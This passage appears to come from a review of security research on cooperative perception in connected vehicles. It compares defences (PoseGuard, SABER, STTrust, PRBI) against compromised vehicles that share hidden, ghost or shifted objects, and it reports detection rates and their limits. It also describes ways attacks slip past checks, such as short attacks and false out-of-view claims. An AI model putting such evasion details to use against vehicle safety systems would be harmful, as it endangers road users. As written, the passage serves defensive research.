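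Small shifts matter because driving software uses recent positions to predict where a car is going. In simulated drives, moving a neighbouring car towards the victim's lane caused needless braking in 9 of 12 cases. Moving a stopped car out of the lane delayed necessary braking in 4 of 10.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose a defence, PoseGuard, that compares the vehicles' data only around objects that could affect the victim's driving. Earlier defences averaged over the whole scene, so a change to one car almost disappeared. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, PoseGuard caught 58% to 84% of the small shifts in simulated scenarios and about half in real-road data.

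PoseGuard works mainly because the attack makes the false data unusually strong, so that it outweighs honest data. When a simpler version of the attack kept the data at normal strength, PoseGuard's detection rate fell to between 9% and 15%. That version still moved the car to roughly the intended place in 42% to 68% of simulated cases.

### Judging a sender over many messages

A vehicle can also rate a neighbour on its past messages, so that one late message matters less. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) gives each vehicle a trust score between 0 and 1, based on how well its data agrees with data from trusted vehicles and with physical laws. But a taxi that hides one car and reports twenty others correctly can keep a good score.

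*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called SABER. If a vehicle repeatedly gets one object wrong, SABER keeps a separate score for that vehicle's reports about that object. The lowest such score limits the vehicle's overall trust. The team tested SABER on 688 simulated cases, with attacks lasting ten scans. The table gives the results when vehicles share finished object lists and an attacker falsifies one object.

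| System | Attack | Attackers flagged | Honest vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | Hidden object | 97.2% | 14.5% |
| SABER | Hidden object | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| MATE | Ghost object | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| SABER | Ghost object | 100% | 5.6% |

These rates aren't directly comparable with CAD's, because SABER flags vehicles after a series of scans, while CAD flags places in a single scan. Both teams used scenes from the same simulated dataset, OPV2V.

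SABER sensibly treats a lost message as no evidence either way, since otherwise every radio failure would look like an attempt to hide an object. It also doesn't penalise a vehicle for leaving out an object it reports it can't see. A compromised taxi could exploit this by falsely reporting that the oncoming car is out of view. Liu and colleagues exclude that case because the taxi would be withholding information, not supplying a false observation.

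Late messages could be a bigger problem. SABER matches a report to a known object only if the two outlines overlap by at least 0.3, measured as the shared area divided by the total area they cover. A 4.5-metre car reported 3 metres out of place has an overlap of 1.5 ÷ 7.5 = 0.2. Unless SABER corrected for the report's age, it would count the report both as missing the real car and as showing one that isn't there. One such report would have little effect, but an honest taxi whose clock was always 0.1 seconds out might look like an attacker. Liu and colleagues' main tests don't include delays, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

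Building up a record also takes time. SABER detected ghosts in shared object lists much better when the attack lasted ten scans instead of seven. Ten scans take about a second, in which the oncoming car travels 30 metres. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attack of one or two scans may end before SABER reacts.

### When only one vehicle can see the object

The main objection to cross-checking is that it needs a second, honest view. If only the compromised taxi can see the road behind the lorry, no other vehicle can contradict its report. If most of the nearby vehicles are compromised, the honest one's report looks like the false one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge both limits. In their tests, a second attacker lowered CAD's detection rate by 5% on average.

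They reply that such blind spots are rare close to the victim, where honest vehicles' maps covered 99.9% of the ground within 10 metres and 95.6% within 30 metres. But every scene had at least three connected vehicles, and coverage would be lower on a road with fewer. Thirty metres is also a short distance at a fast junction, where an oncoming car would cover it in a second.

*Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the objection further, arguing that shared data is most valuable where the receiver can least verify it. The paper's attack concentrates false data in areas the victim observes poorly. When the attacker knew the victim's model, the attack got past two earlier cross-checks in 86% to 100% of cases. Zhang, Zhang and Mao counter that blind spots tend to be far from the victim,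 often more than 20 metres away, so errors there rarely cause danger. Their argument is more convincing for slow traffic than for the van at the junction.

Lin and colleagues' own defence, STTrust, also looks for objects that suddenly appear, vanish or jump between scans. It accepts data from a new vehicle only after five consistent scans in a row. If it can't compare a message with earlier ones, for example because of a gap in the sequence, it ignores the message but doesn't lower the sender's score.

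In simulation, STTrust rejected 95% to 100% of attackers but also about 30% of honest partners. If one vehicle in 1,000 were compromised, only about one rejection in 300 would involve an attacker. A rejection therefore justifies ignoring the message but is only weak evidence that the sender is compromised.

Ignoring so many honest messages reduced accuracy only slightly on OPV2V, where STTrust recovered 96% to 97% of the accuracy that a defence could have restored. On V2XSet, a simulated dataset with realistic noise, it recovered 43% to 78%. Noise may explain part of that drop, but the datasets also differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delay. On recordings from real roads, STTrust recovered all of the recoverable accuracy. However, those recordings involve only two vehicles, so the ideal defence was to ignore the other one. Ignoring the other vehicle would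 protect the van from false data but leave it unable to see past the lorry.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, take on the case where several vehicles are compromised, possibly including the receiver's own sensor data. Their system, PRBI, uses the last reliable scan as its reference. The detected objects in consecutive scans normally have a similarity of about 0.8, but under attack it rarely exceeded 0.3. For each new scan, PRBI splits the vehicles into two groups and compares each group's combined view with the reference. A group with no compromised vehicle should pass. PRBI estimates the number of compromised vehicles from the share of checks that vehicles pass:

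number compromised ≈ log₂(1 ÷ share passed)

If a quarter of the groups pass, the estimate is two. In a preliminary test with five vehicles and random groups, the share of passing groups took 21 to 40 scans to settle, or about two to four seconds. PRBI then identifies the vehicles that have almost never been in a passing group. PRBI restored detection precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its level before the attack.

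PRBI assumes that the first scan is correct, so an attack already under way could corrupt the reference. A small, steady shift would probably pass the check because each scan would closely resemble the last. Late messages could make an honest group fail if they showed enough objects out of place.

None of these replies settles the simplest case, in which one honest vehicle reports an oncoming car, the compromised taxi reports an empty road, and the van can't see for itself. Liu and colleagues concede that if the two vehicles have similar records, the van can't tell which is right. CAD treats ground as unknown when other vehicles' maps conflict and the van's own sensors can't resolve the conflict. A van that waited whenever the road ahead was unknown would be safe from the hidden car, but an attacker could keep it waiting.
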